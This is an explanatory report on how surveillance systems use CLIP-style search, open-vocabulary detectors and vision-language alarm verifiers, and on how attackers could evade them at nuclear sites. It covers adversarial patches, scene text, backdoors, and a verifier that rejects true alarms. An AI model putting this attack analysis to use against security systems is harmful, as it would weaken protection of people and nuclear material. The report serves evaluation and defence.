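# Vulnerabilities of open-vocabulary and vision-language models in video surveillance

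## How security cameras came to use models that match images with words

Video analytics software picks out people, vehicles and events in camera footage, so guards do not have to watch every screen. In the past few years, makers of security video systems have added functions that accept plain language. A guard can search recordings by typing "person in a red jacket", set up an alert by describing what should trigger it, or have a model check the video behind an alarm and confirm or reject it (alarm verification). These functions run on foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and others reuse for many tasks.

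An attacker can mislead such models with readable text in the scene or with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to disturb a model's output. Someone with access to a model before deployment can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off later. Many products build on a handful of public models, so they may share the same weaknesses. A missed detection would do the most harm at sites that hold nuclear material.

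### From fixed lists to free text

Older video analytics use a closed-set detector, a model that finds only the object classes fixed in its training. The camera maker Axis still offers this kind of search alongside the new one, and its white paper *Free-text search* (2026) describes both in the recording software AXIS Camera Station Pro. In the older method, the camera attaches metadata to each moving object, recording its type (person, kind of vehicle, or unknown), the colour of clothing or bodywork, licence plate, speed, place and time. The operator then picks from lists, first "vehicle", then "car", then "blue". Axis rates the results as highly precise, but operators can't search for a ladder unless engineers put ladders on the list, and adding them means collecting labelled pictures and training the model again.

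A free-text query removes that step. But because a guard might type any phrase, a tester can no longer check every query before a site buys the system, as they could with twenty fixed classes.

### CLIP and the similarity score

Most free-text search derives from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in January 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks. A vision encoder, also called a backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or feature vector, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images and their captions from the internet, so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings.

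The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$,

$$s(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x\cdot t$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, $x=(3,4)$ and $t=(4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity score is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Scores can run from −1 to 1, and higher means a better match. If a system scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, the dot product alone gives the same result.

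Training proceeds in batches. The computer takes $N$ image-caption pairs, embeds them all and compares every image with every caption, which gives $N^2$ scores. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption and lower with the other $N-1$. For image $i$ the quantity to make small is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a number that sets how heavily near misses count. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. This is the "contrastive" part of the name. The formula depends only on the differences between scores: add 0.1 to all of them and $L_i$ stays the same. CLIP therefore learns to put the right caption above the wrong ones, and a score of 0.31 is no probability of anything.

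Suppose a guard searches for "person carrying a ladder" and the system holds three image crops. In this invented example, a man with a ladder scores 0.31, a man with a long pipe 0.27, and a cyclist 0.22. The search shows all three in that order, and the guard picks out the man with the ladder at a glance and ignores the other two.

An automatic alert requires a yes-or-no decision for each crop, because no one is there to look over a ranked list. The installer therefore sets a threshold. At 0.25, for example, the ladder and the pipe both raise an alert, while the cyclist does not. Raising the threshold to 0.28 excludes the pipe but leaves the real match only 0.03 above the threshold. A ranked search without a threshold returns its best three crops even on a day when nobody carried a ladder.

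### Detectors that take a text prompt

CLIP scores a whole picture and does not locate objects within it. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt, usually by making the same kind of comparison for parts of the picture. *InterHier* (2026) describes the common two-stage design. A network first proposes regions that probably contain an object and computes an embedding for each. A closed-set detector would then label each region using a classifier with one fixed set of weights per class. An open-vocabulary detector replaces those weights with text embeddings, so the operator can look for something new by changing the prompt. If the prompt lists "person", "ladder" and "van", the detector computes the cosine similarity between each region's embedding and each of the three text embeddings, then assigns the label with the highest similarity. A separate part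 of the network adjusts the edges of the box.

Detectors differ in how early they combine text with image features. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two separate until the final comparison, which makes the detector fast and lets a system store region embeddings and search them months later, much as a CLIP search does with crops. YOLO-World, a popular detector from the fast YOLO family, uses the text earlier. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) explains that it encodes the prompt once with CLIP's text encoder, then uses the result both while combining image features and when labeling regions. The same paper notes that YOLO-World compresses each expression into a single text feature, so it cannot match attributes, positions and relations word by word. Its image features come from a YOLO network, so a product can contain CLIP's text encoder without CLIP's vision encoder.

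Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, mix words and image at nearly every stage. After a first exchange of information between the two, the detector has more than 10,000 image positions and at most 256 text tokens (words or pieces of words). It takes the dot product of each position with each token, notes each position's best score, and keeps the 900 positions that score highest:

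$$I=\mathrm{Top}_{900}\left(\max_{\text{tokens}} X_I X_T^{\top}\right)$$

Here $X_I$ holds the image features and $X_T$ the text features. A decoder then refines these 900 candidates into boxes, using the image and text features again in every layer. A final dot product with the text tokens determines the labels. The prompt therefore affects both which regions the detector selects and how it labels them. Grounding DINO uses a Swin Transformer for images and BERT for text, neither of which comes from CLIP.

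A more recent design is SAM 3, from Meta. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built it to detect, outline and track every instance of a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus". The detector and the tracker share one vision encoder, the Perception Encoder. SAM 3 splits recognition from location. A presence score estimates whether the named thing appears anywhere in the frame, each candidate region gets a score on the assumption that it does, and the final score is the product:

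$$p(\text{region matches})=p(\text{phrase present})\times p(\text{region matches}\mid\text{phrase present})$$

The score of every box in a frame is multiplied by the same presence score. As a made-up example, a box that scores 0.9 ends up at 0.72 if the presence score is 0.8, and at 0.18 if it is 0.2.

All of these are in current use. *UAV-OVVIS* (July 2026), a system for drone video, took YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and SAM 3 as its representative open-vocabulary detectors, and *Ref-YOLO-World* (November 2026) discussed YOLO-World, WeDetect and YOLOE as the efficient options. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present the newest version of YOLOE in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, pairing a new YOLO detector with the text encoder MobileCLIP2.

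The choice of model depends largely on the available hardware. The closed-set YOLO26 detectors need between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4, a modest card. SAM 3 needs 30 milliseconds for an image with more than a hundred objects on an H200, a large data-centre processor. On video, Carion and colleagues report near real-time speed for about five objects at once. SAM 3 needs more computing power, but it reaches an average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, a test with over a thousand object classes, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Average precision is scored out of 100, with penalties for missed objects and false finds. Jocher and colleagues report 40.6 for their largest open-vocabulary model on a smaller part of LVIS, but the test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison.

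### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with a text prompt and outputs text. CLIP-style models also process images and text, but they output embeddings.

A VLM starts with a vision encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model; LLaVA, an early open VLM, used CLIP's encoder directly. The encoder divides a frame into small patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted vectors and the operator's instructions as one long sequence and writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. For video, the software samples frames and feeds them in order. A CLIP search keeps one vector per picture, whereas a VLM uses hundreds or thousands, so it can describe who did what to whom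 but needs far more computation.

This process yields no similarity score that an installer could compare with a threshold. To get a decision from a VLM, developers ask for a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, and have a simple program look for that word. The program can make errors when the word appears in ordinary language. NVIDIA's video search and summarization blueprint is a kit of models and software from which other companies build products. Its *Release Notes* report that in version 3.2.0, any caption containing "yes" or "true" produced a spurious incident record.

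The VLMs in such systems are replaced quickly, according to the same notes. Version 3.2.0 made NVIDIA's own Cosmos Reason 2 the default and added support for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The bug-fix release that followed changed the default to Cosmos Reason 3 Nano, which version 3.3.0 still uses. The default detector in the alert workflow, however, is still Grounding DINO, from 2023.

### One crop, one vector: Axis and Verkada

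In the Axis system, the camera detects a moving object, follows it, and selects one cropped image to represent it. The recording server decodes the video, extracts that crop, and passes it to the foundation model, whose image part turns it into a feature vector. The server stores this one vector in a database. If the site has turned on background processing, the server does this continuously; otherwise it does so when somebody searches, which makes the search slower.

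The operator types a query in English. A separate moderation model checks it and rejects queries that contain slurs, labels such as "criminal", or references to ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or emotions. The text part of the foundation model turns an accepted query into a feature vector, which the server compares with the stored vectors. The operator then sees thumbnails sorted by best match, each with the camera name, date and time. The software logs every query so administrators can review who searched for what.

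These steps determine much of what the search can and cannot find. It mostly misses stationary objects, because the camera makes a crop only when something moves. Actions such as falling or running are hard to find in a still image, and places are hard to find because the crop leaves out most of the surroundings. Axis warns users about each of these limits, and about searches that use counting ("three persons") or slang. The search also relies on a single picture, so if a person's body hides the ladder in the chosen crop, the stored vector does not represent the ladder, even if the rest of the recording shows it clearly. An auditor cannot check for this by opening the database, because the numbers in a feature vector have no readable meaning by themselves.

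Two details in the white paper matter more to a high-security site than to an office. Axis recommends queries about writing, such as "van with text Axis", so words in the scene influence the match. The search function also contacts Axis cloud services once a week to check whether its models need an update. If the connection fails, free-text search stops until the connection is restored, which is awkward for a facility that keeps its video network off the internet.

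Verkada, which sells cameras with a cloud service, introduced natural-language search in May 2024. Its paper *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* describes a similar chain with the work divided differently. The camera detects objects such as people and vehicles and produces high-quality crops of them. A CLIP model in the cloud embeds the crops, and a custom database stores the embeddings, more than 800 million a day from over 31,000 organisations. A search first filters the embeddings by time range, camera and object type, then takes the dot product of the query embedding with each one that remains. Many vector databases approximate this step to save time, but Verkada calculates it exactly to avoid missing relevant matches.

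Axis describes a sorted list of results. Verkada adds what it calls dynamic score thresholding, which sets the minimum score for a match and so cuts the list off, as the 0.25 did in the ladder example. The company does not explain how the system picks that score. The filter on object type still relies on fixed class labels, the oldest kind of analytics. When it is on, a crop that the camera has labelled wrongly is never compared with the guard's words.

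### NVIDIA's blueprint: detect, embed, caption, verify

NVIDIA's video search and summarization blueprint uses nearly every type of model described so far. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, one service detects and tracks objects, a second computes embeddings of video for search, and a third runs a VLM that writes captions and flags incidents. Other services apply rules to the detections and check the resulting alerts. Developers can use only the parts they need and replace the models.

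NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes how version 3.3.0 handles alerts. Grounding DINO searches the live video, by default for anything matching the single word "person", and outputs a box around each match. A program called Behavior Analytics tracks the boxes and raises an alert when an object breaks a rule, for example by entering a restricted zone. The VLM runs only after an alert, when it receives the clip from around that moment and answers yes or no to a question the site has written for that type of alert. A site that needs to save computing power can replace Grounding DINO with RT-DETR, a lighter closed-set detector.

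The exact workings of the check appear in NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice*, the documentation for the earlier version 3.0.0. The service receives the alert, uses the camera's identity and the start and end times to fetch the video, sends video and prompt to the VLM, and files the answer with the model's reasoning. By default the VLM worked from five sampled frames. The answer becomes one of three verdicts:

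- *confirmed*: the VLM judged the alert to be true
- *rejected*: the VLM judged it to be false
- *unverified*: an error kept the check from finishing

"Unverified" means that a technical fault occurred, not that the VLM was unsure. A VLM that cannot tell what is happening in a dark clip has no verdict for uncertainty, so it must decide one way or the other.

NVIDIA presents verification as a way to reduce false alarms. The VLM receives only clips that the detector and the rules have already picked out, so it can dismiss an alert but cannot raise one that they missed. The alternative, which NVIDIA calls real-time alerts, sends every stretch of video to the VLM at regular intervals, which covers a wider range of events but needs more processing power. NVIDIA also warns that, with verification, the detector may produce alerts faster than the VLM can check them, which can drastically increase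 the backlog and the delay.

For search, the blueprint computes two sorts of embeddings, as NVIDIA's *Search* explains. SigLIP2, a CLIP-style model, embeds detected objects and serves queries about appearance ("green jacket"). Cosmos-Embed1 embeds stretches of video and serves queries about actions ("carrying boxes"). A language model reads the guard's query and chooses between them. If the query mixes both, the system finds clips by action first and then reorders them with the formula

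$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{r+60}+0.5\,a$$

where $r$ is the clip's rank in the action search and $a$ its normalised appearance score. With these default numbers, appearance decides nearly everything. First and tenth place in the action search differ by 1/61 − 1/70, about 0.002, and if $a$ runs from 0 to 1, a difference of half a hundredth in $a$ outweighs that. The action search settles which clips are in the running, and SigLIP2 largely settles their order.

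A VLM that NVIDIA calls the critic then checks the results. It breaks the query into conditions, such as "person", "carrying boxes" and "yellow safety vest", then marks each clip as confirmed or rejected and notes which conditions the clip meets. The critic is on by default, but a user can switch it off for any query. A system built without a VLM labels every result "unverified".

### Milestone and Frigate

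Milestone Systems, which makes the video management software XProtect, began selling a VLM in December 2025. *Milestone Launches Vision Language Model (VLM)* (2025) announced two products built on Hafnia, a model that specialises in traffic. One is an XProtect add-on that returns a text summary when the user sends a video snippet and a prompt. Existing alarm rules can also trigger summaries automatically. The other product lets outside developers use the model over the internet for a fee per call. Milestone Systems cites early reports that the summaries could reduce operators' false-alarm fatigue by up to 30 per cent, but does not say how the reduction was measured.

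Hafnia builds on Cosmos Reason, the same family of VLMs that checks alerts in NVIDIA's blueprint. NVIDIA describes Cosmos Reason as open and fully customisable, and lets anyone download its trained weights. Milestone fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 75,000 hours of its own real-world video, with separate versions for Europe and the United States.

Frigate is an open-source video recorder that runs on the owner's own hardware. Frigate's *Semantic Search* describes using CLIP to search thumbnails of tracked objects. Users can also search text descriptions of the objects, which a generative model can write. Frigate's automatic triggers compare a new thumbnail with a reference image, or a new description with a reference text. Users cannot set a typed phrase to trigger on a thumbnail, because Frigate's developers consider CLIP scores too inconsistent for a fixed cutoff.

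Users choose between two versions of the model, Jina AI CLIP v1 and v2. A query embedding from one version cannot be meaningfully compared with an image embedding from the other, so anyone who switches must have Frigate recompute all stored embeddings.

### What each maker discloses

An evaluator who knows the exact model can download it and test it away from the site, though how far this is possible varies a good deal.

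| System | What the maker discloses about the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Axis free-text search | An open-source foundation model with more than 2.5 billion parameters, trained on billions of image-text pairs; Axis fine-tuned it for surveillance | The model's name, version and original developer; the amount of fine-tuning data |
| Verkada search | An "open source version" of a CLIP model | Name, version and size; whether Verkada fine-tuned it; the detector on the camera |
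| NVIDIA blueprint | Grounding DINO or RT-DETR for detection, SigLIP2 and Cosmos-Embed1 for search, Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner as the default VLM, with the exact VLM files | Which models a finished product contains, since builders can replace them |
| Milestone Systems Hafnia | NVIDIA Cosmos Reason, fine-tuned on 75,000 hours of video | Version and size of Cosmos Reason |
| Frigate search | Jina AI CLIP v1 or v2, in a small or a large edition | Nothing that a tester of these two models would need; owners who plug in another model must document it themselves |

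"Open-source CLIP" could mean any of several models, because different organisations have published CLIP-style models that vary in size and training data. A named model can also be based on one that isn't named. NVIDIA has a method that speeds up processing by discarding redundant parts of a video. It restricts the method to models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and also reports using it on Cosmos 3 Super, with about 20 per cent less delay and 1 per cent less accuracy. That suggests the Cosmos 3 models share Qwen3-VL's design. Only tests can show whether models with a common origin also share a weakness.

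## What it means to evade a search, an alert or an alarm check

Evasion means changing what the camera sees so that a working, unmodified model gives the wrong output. *Evasion Attacks*, a brief from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Farrell, 2023), similarly assumes that the model is fixed and that the attacker cannot meaningfully alter its training data or anything else about it. The form of a wrong output depends on the function, since a search returns a ranked list, an alert rule raises an alarm or does not, and a verifier gives a verdict on an alarm. Fooling the same vision encoder can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

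### Search

An attacker evades a search when the right clip ranks below the results that anyone looks at. If a guard looks at the first $K$ results and the right clip is at rank $r$, the search fails when $r>K$, even though the guard could find the clip by scrolling further.

How far an attack must lower a clip's similarity score to hide it from a search depends on the other clips in the collection. Suppose the score falls from 0.31, the highest in the collection, to 0.24. At a quiet site, six other clips might score between those two numbers, so the clip drops to seventh place and stays on the first screen of results. At a busy gate, there might be 400 such clips, and it drops to 401st place. The fall in score alone therefore doesn't show whether the search failed. To show that, a tester needs to rank the clip against a collection about as large as the site's own.

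Some systems search captions written by a VLM. *Needle in a case* (2026), a forensic study, compares this approach with CLIP similarity. If the caption leaves out the ladder, a search for "ladder" may not return the image at any rank. With either design, the guard can try other words, so an attack that works against one query may fail against the next.

### Alerts

An attacker evades an alert when an event covered by the rule occurs and the model raises no alert. The model usually sees the event in many frames. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of catching a disguised object in any one frame, and one catch is enough to raise the alert. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the object in ten frames would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. But frames from one camera are not independent, because whatever misled the model in one frame is probably still there in the next. In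 the extreme case, ten frames give no better chance of detection than one, and the chance of a miss stays at 70 per cent. The miss rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often the alert fails, which has to be measured by testing whole events.

### Why a verifier can lose an alarm that a sensor raised

An attacker evades alarm verification when the verifier rejects a true alarm. Unlike evading a search or an alert, this happens after the site has already detected the intrusion.

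The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides detection into two steps in its handbook on designing physical protection systems. A sensor generates an alarm, and an operator then assesses whether an intrusion caused it. The probability of detection is the product of the two:

$$P_{\text{detection}}=P_{\text{sensing}}\times P_{\text{assessment}}$$

A verifier placed between the sensor and the operator adds another factor to this product. In a hypothetical example, a fence sensor catches 95 per cent of intrusions and the verifier confirms 90 per cent of true alarms, so the operator receives alarms for 85.5 per cent of intrusions (0.95 × 0.90). If the verifier confirms only 40 per cent of true alarms under attack, the operator receives alarms for 38 per cent of intrusions (0.95 × 0.40). Out of 1,000 intrusions, the sensor misses 50 in both cases, but the verifier discards 95 true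 alarms in normal conditions and 570 under attack.

An extra alert works the opposite way, by adding to the sensor's detections. Suppose the site keeps the fence sensor, which catches 95 per cent of intrusions, and adds a camera alert that catches 60 per cent of those the sensor misses. Together they catch 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 98 per cent. An attack that makes the camera model useless returns the site to 95 per cent.

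| Arrangement | Intrusions whose alarm reaches a guard, normally | Under attack on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fence sensor alone | 95% | 95% |
| Fence sensor plus an extra camera alert | 98% | 95%, if the camera model catches nothing |
| Fence sensor followed by a verifier | 85.5% | 38%, if the verifier confirms 40% of true alarms |

Search belongs with the extra alert here, since a failed search cancels nothing that a sensor reported.

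The IAEA describes the same trade-off in hardware. Two sensors joined by an AND gate raise an alarm only if both respond, which cuts nuisance alarms (alarms with a harmless cause) but also lowers the probability of sensing. The agency also advises sites to combine different kinds of sensor, so that an intruder cannot defeat several of them by the same method. That advice assumes that each sensor can raise an alarm by itself. If a verifier can cancel a sensor's alarm, an intruder who fools the verifier does not need to defeat the sensor, so using different kinds of sensor gives less protection.

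How much a site loses depends on what happens to a rejected alarm. If the software only moves it down the guard's screen, the failure is like a poor search ranking, and someone may still notice the alarm in time. The figure of 40 per cent is also invented, and no data sheet could supply the real one. The IAEA warns that nobody can assign a specific probability of detection to a sensor, because conditions vary between installations, and it calls for periodic performance tests. Models are no easier to certify. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs found in cryptography.

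An alert also stops being an extra safeguard if the site cuts another safeguard in return. Y-12, a US plant in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, was ordered in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget. Officials gave new and enhanced technology as one of the main reasons for the smaller budget, and the security contractor ended nightly interior patrols and reduced the number of roving ones. In July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General reported these details in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The case involved no AI model, but the guards' mistakes are useful precedents for cases that don't clearly fit the definition of evasion.

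### A person detected but described as harmless

Officers at Y-12 heard the trespassers hammering on the building's outer wall and mistook them for maintenance workers. A VLM could make the same mistake if it detected a person at a fence but described them as doing repairs.

Whether this counts as evasion depends on the task the site gave the model. A rule that raises an alert for any person has still worked, but a verifier that had to say whether the person was an intruder has fully failed if it rejected the alarm because of something the attacker put in the scene. The IAEA's definition of assessment supports this reading, because it includes finding the cause of an alarm and deciding whether an adversary was behind it. In a search, the clip would be hard to find under "intruder" but easy to find under "person at fence".

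Showing the same clip to a trained guard is a useful check. If the guard also sees a repair job, the clip probably lacks the information needed to tell whether it is one, and a better model would not help much. The Y-12 officers said they often received no notice of scheduled maintenance. A list of who was due to work at the fence that night would have been more useful to them than the video.

### A clip found a day late

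A search that finds the right clip the next morning is a success for an investigator but too late for the guards on duty. IAEA guidance on evaluating protection systems defines the probability of interruption as the chance that responders reach the adversaries before the adversaries complete the act. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, material from an international training course, breaks down the time this takes into detection, communication of the alarm, assessment, the call to the response force and its deployment.

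If an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the fence to the target and the response force needs five minutes to arrive, three minutes remain for everything else, including the verifier. If the verifier rejects the alarm and a guard finds the clip 20 minutes later, the attacker has evaded the check, even though the system had the clip all along. Every test of a live function therefore needs a deadline based on the site's own response times. A capacity problem, such as a backlog, can also make an alarm late without anyone having misled the model.

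### A flood of false alarms

An attacker might leave the real intrusion visible but cause so many other alarms that staff stop paying attention. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, treats this separately from evading the model. In MITRE D3FEND, *Evade AI Model* covers data that prevents a model from correctly identifying what is in front of it, while *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* covers extra detections that waste analysts' time. The distinction makes sense for video because a model that reports the real intruder along with 300 false alarms has not missed the intruder. A test of the model alone would record a success, and testers would see the failure only if they measured what the guards do.

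Floods of false alarms also happen without an attacker. A senior official told the Y-12 investigators that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that Y-12 later installed a new alarm system but kept old sensors and wiring cabinets, and that the resulting incompatibilities significantly increased false or nuisance alarms. Guards also miss real events. During the 2012 break-in, an officer operating a camera that showed the trespassers did not notice them.

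This is the best argument for a verifier, and the earlier calculation left it out by stopping at the point where an alarm reaches a guard. Suppose that a guard who faces constant nuisance alarms recognises 80 per cent of the true ones, and that a guard with a quieter screen recognises 95 per cent. With the same fence sensor:

- without a verifier: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76
- with a verifier, normally: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81
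- with a verifier, under attack: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36

With these numbers, the verifier improves detection as long as it confirms more than about 84 per cent of true alarms (0.80 divided by 0.95). A site could get better results in normal use and still be far worse off during an attack on the verifier.

### Hacking the network and tampering with training

The definition of evasion used here covers only changes to what the camera sees. It excludes breaking into the camera network, where an intruder could replace the video or switch off an alert however good the model is. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity. Farrell does count one kind of digital manipulation as evasion, which is changing pixel values in an image before it reaches the model. The definition here excludes that too, because in a surveillance system it would normally require access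 to the video stream.

NIST places evasion at the deployment stage, when the model is in use, and poisoning at the training stage, when an attacker may control some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. A backdoor involves both stages, and its result can look the same as evasion to a guard, since a person walks past and no alarm appears.

Investigators may be able to distinguish evasion from replaced video or a modified model afterwards. If someone replaced the video, the recording may not match what happened in front of the camera. If someone evaded the model, the recording is genuine, and a clean copy of the model should make the same mistake when given the same frames and settings. If someone modified only the site's copy, a clean copy should give a different answer. But if the developer's released version already contained the backdoor, every copy has it,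 so investigators can't detect it by comparing copies.

### Reviewing safeguards footage

Most public information about foundation models and video at nuclear facilities concerns safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Inspectors from the IAEA and, in the European Union, Euratom review footage recorded between their visits. Security staff, by contrast, protect the material and the plant against theft and sabotage while an attack is under way.

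Safeguards and intruder detection have different deadlines. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the IAEA's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. A review finished overnight may be quick enough for safeguards but too late to stop an intruder. The likely adversary also differs, because safeguards must allow for a state that controls the facility and everything in front of the cameras.

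*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes review tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that use multimodal embeddings, of which CLIP's are one example. The team used the toolkit during a training exercise to capture images representative of safeguards work. The software processed the object detection results overnight, and the team presented them on the last day to participants, who liked being able to query the images with text prompts. An analyst uses FatCat to review images after the event, so evading it would mostly mean evading a search. An analyst who suspects something is missing can try another prompt or go back to the footage.

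A tool already in use at Euratom filters out much more. It can reduce the events that need focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, which is the European Commission's research service, developed the tool with inspectors, who trained it to pick out periods when relevant activity may have occurred. The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Nothing in it suggests that the tool is a VLM. The tool's structure still resembles a verifier's, because inspectors would not closely review an event wrongly placed among the other 689, although they could return to the recording.

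The IAEA is at an earlier stage with text-driven tools. At a workshop in January 2025, 30 outside experts discussed AI with its safeguards staff. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, notes that AI already helps to review surveillance footage. It lists as ideas to explore the use of multimodal models to spot unexpected movements and to search images in plain language. It also states that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

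### Guarding a nuclear site

Interest in AI for live protection is strong, but not equally strong for every kind of model. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of 15 experts from four US national laboratories through a questionnaire and two discussions in August 2025. A majority chose physical security monitoring as a priority, including video surveillance, perimeter intrusion detection and alarm assessment. Cyber security received similar support, and many also ranked insider threat detection highly.

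The same experts disagreed about language and foundation models. Some saw a use for them in summarising documents, writing training scenarios or searching logs and emails for signs of an insider. One expert wrote, "I see no clear use case for LLMs at this point." Others worried about invented answers, or about models trained by a hostile country or organisation, and one wanted any model benchmarked for the mission before use. Support for AI in video monitoring therefore doesn't imply support for using VLMs to verify alarms. The survey was also small, with some laboratories answering as a group, and it collected opinions rather than measuring how any system performed.

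A brief search of English-language web pages found no public example of a VLM in live use protecting a nuclear site. The nearest case is NOS Security, a platform that the US developer The Nuclear Company announced in 2026. World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform* describes a single system that combines AI-enabled monitoring, drones, robots, sensors and cyber defence. The company is deploying it first for its own construction and development work. In its announcement, the company does not name a VLM or say whether any model can dismiss an alarm.

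The lack of a public example is weak evidence that no nuclear site uses such a system, because operators keep details of their protection systems confidential. Experts have also given the question little public attention. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings where AI developers and nuclear security specialists discussed how criminals might misuse advanced models. The project deliberately left out weaknesses in AI systems that nuclear facilities install.

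## Errors these models make without an attacker

An attack result needs a baseline from the same model, footage and prompt, with nothing altered, because the model may miss people even without an attack. Suppose a model misses the person in 75 of 100 clips, and in 80 when a tester puts a printed pattern in front of the camera. If the original 75 stay missed, the pattern made the model miss the person in five of the 25 clips where it had detected them, a success rate of 20 per cent rather than 80.

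In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each yes-or-no questions about single frames of crime footage. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL missed about 75 per cent of the frames in which human reviewers could recognise the activity.

### How a small error rate becomes a hundred alerts a day

The number of false alerts depends on how much the cameras see as well as on the model. Take a site, with invented numbers, whose cameras track 20,000 objects a day, and an alert rule that wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of harmless ones:

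$$20{,}000\times 0.005=100 \text{ false alerts a day}$$

If one intruder comes that day and the rule catches 90 per cent of intruders, the expected share of alerts that are real is 0.9/(0.9 + 100), or less than 1 per cent. A data sheet could still truthfully list the rule as 99.5 per cent accurate on harmless objects.

To get down to one false alert a day, the site needs a false-match rate of 0.005 per cent. Confirming that rate would take 60,000 independent objects, or three full days of footage, without a false match, because finding none among $n$ independent objects puts the true rate below roughly $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Real objects aren't independent, because the same delivery van may cause the same mistake every morning, so the test should run longer and include different weather and shifts.

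### Why similarity scores make poor alarm thresholds

Raising the threshold fixes this only if right matches score clearly higher than wrong ones. Frigate does not allow triggers that match typed text to images, because relevant and irrelevant images often score too close together and the range of scores varies between sets of images. Its developers also report that the same text and image can score differently over time. A fixed model should give identical inputs the same score, so the cause is more likely to be a changed crop or model version than the comparison itself.

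In an invented example, correct matches at a well-lit gate score between 0.29 and 0.33 and wrong ones between 0.20 and 0.26, so a threshold of 0.28 separates them. At a dark fence, correct matches score between 0.24 and 0.28 and wrong ones between 0.19 and 0.25, so the same threshold would miss nearly every correct match. A separate threshold for the fence would help, but no threshold would remove all the errors there, because the two ranges overlap.

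These errors occur partly because CLIP learns only to rank captions. *NOVA* (2026), a method for finding unusual events in video, identifies two more problems. Text and image embeddings tend to occupy separate regions (the modality gap), so even a fitting description can remain far from its frame. A fixed description also cannot capture how a particular scene normally looks. *VIDE* (2026) describes a related error, in which normal clips score high against descriptions of anomalies.

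Both methods derive their reference for "normal" from the video itself. *NOVA* builds it from the first sampled frames and gives less weight to any that look suspicious, because a few abnormal frames can distort the reference. An intrusion already under way when the video begins is therefore a hard case for *NOVA*.

Frigate's developers recommend a simpler workaround. The user finds three to five good examples by text search and then sets triggers based on similarity to those images. Comparing images with images avoids the modality gap, but a site that has never recorded anyone carrying a ladder along its fence has no example of that to use.

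### What one cropped picture leaves out

Several of the limits Axis states for its search arise because it stores one still crop for each moving object. Actions unfold over time, so a still of someone on the ground could show a fall or a person kneeling to tie a shoe.

Video models receive more frames, but there are gaps between them. If the software samples one frame per second and an action is visible for 0.4 seconds, there is only a 40 per cent chance that any frame shows it. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how well video models keep track of simple events in synthetic videos, giving Gemini 3.6 Flash about one frame per second and Qwen3-VL two. The test scored the events that each model listed with a time, using the F1 score, which combines two measures:

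$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Gemini did best, with an F1 score of only 36.4 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of reported events that are real, with recall, the share of real events that the model reports. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reported far too many events, but the larger versions, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, reported too few.

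Cropping can also cause searches for a certain number of people to fail. If three people walk some distance apart, the camera may save a separate crop of each, so no stored picture shows all three. Axis advises against subjective, vague or overly specific descriptions. A guard looking for a "suspicious man" has to search for something visible instead, such as a man with a crowbar.

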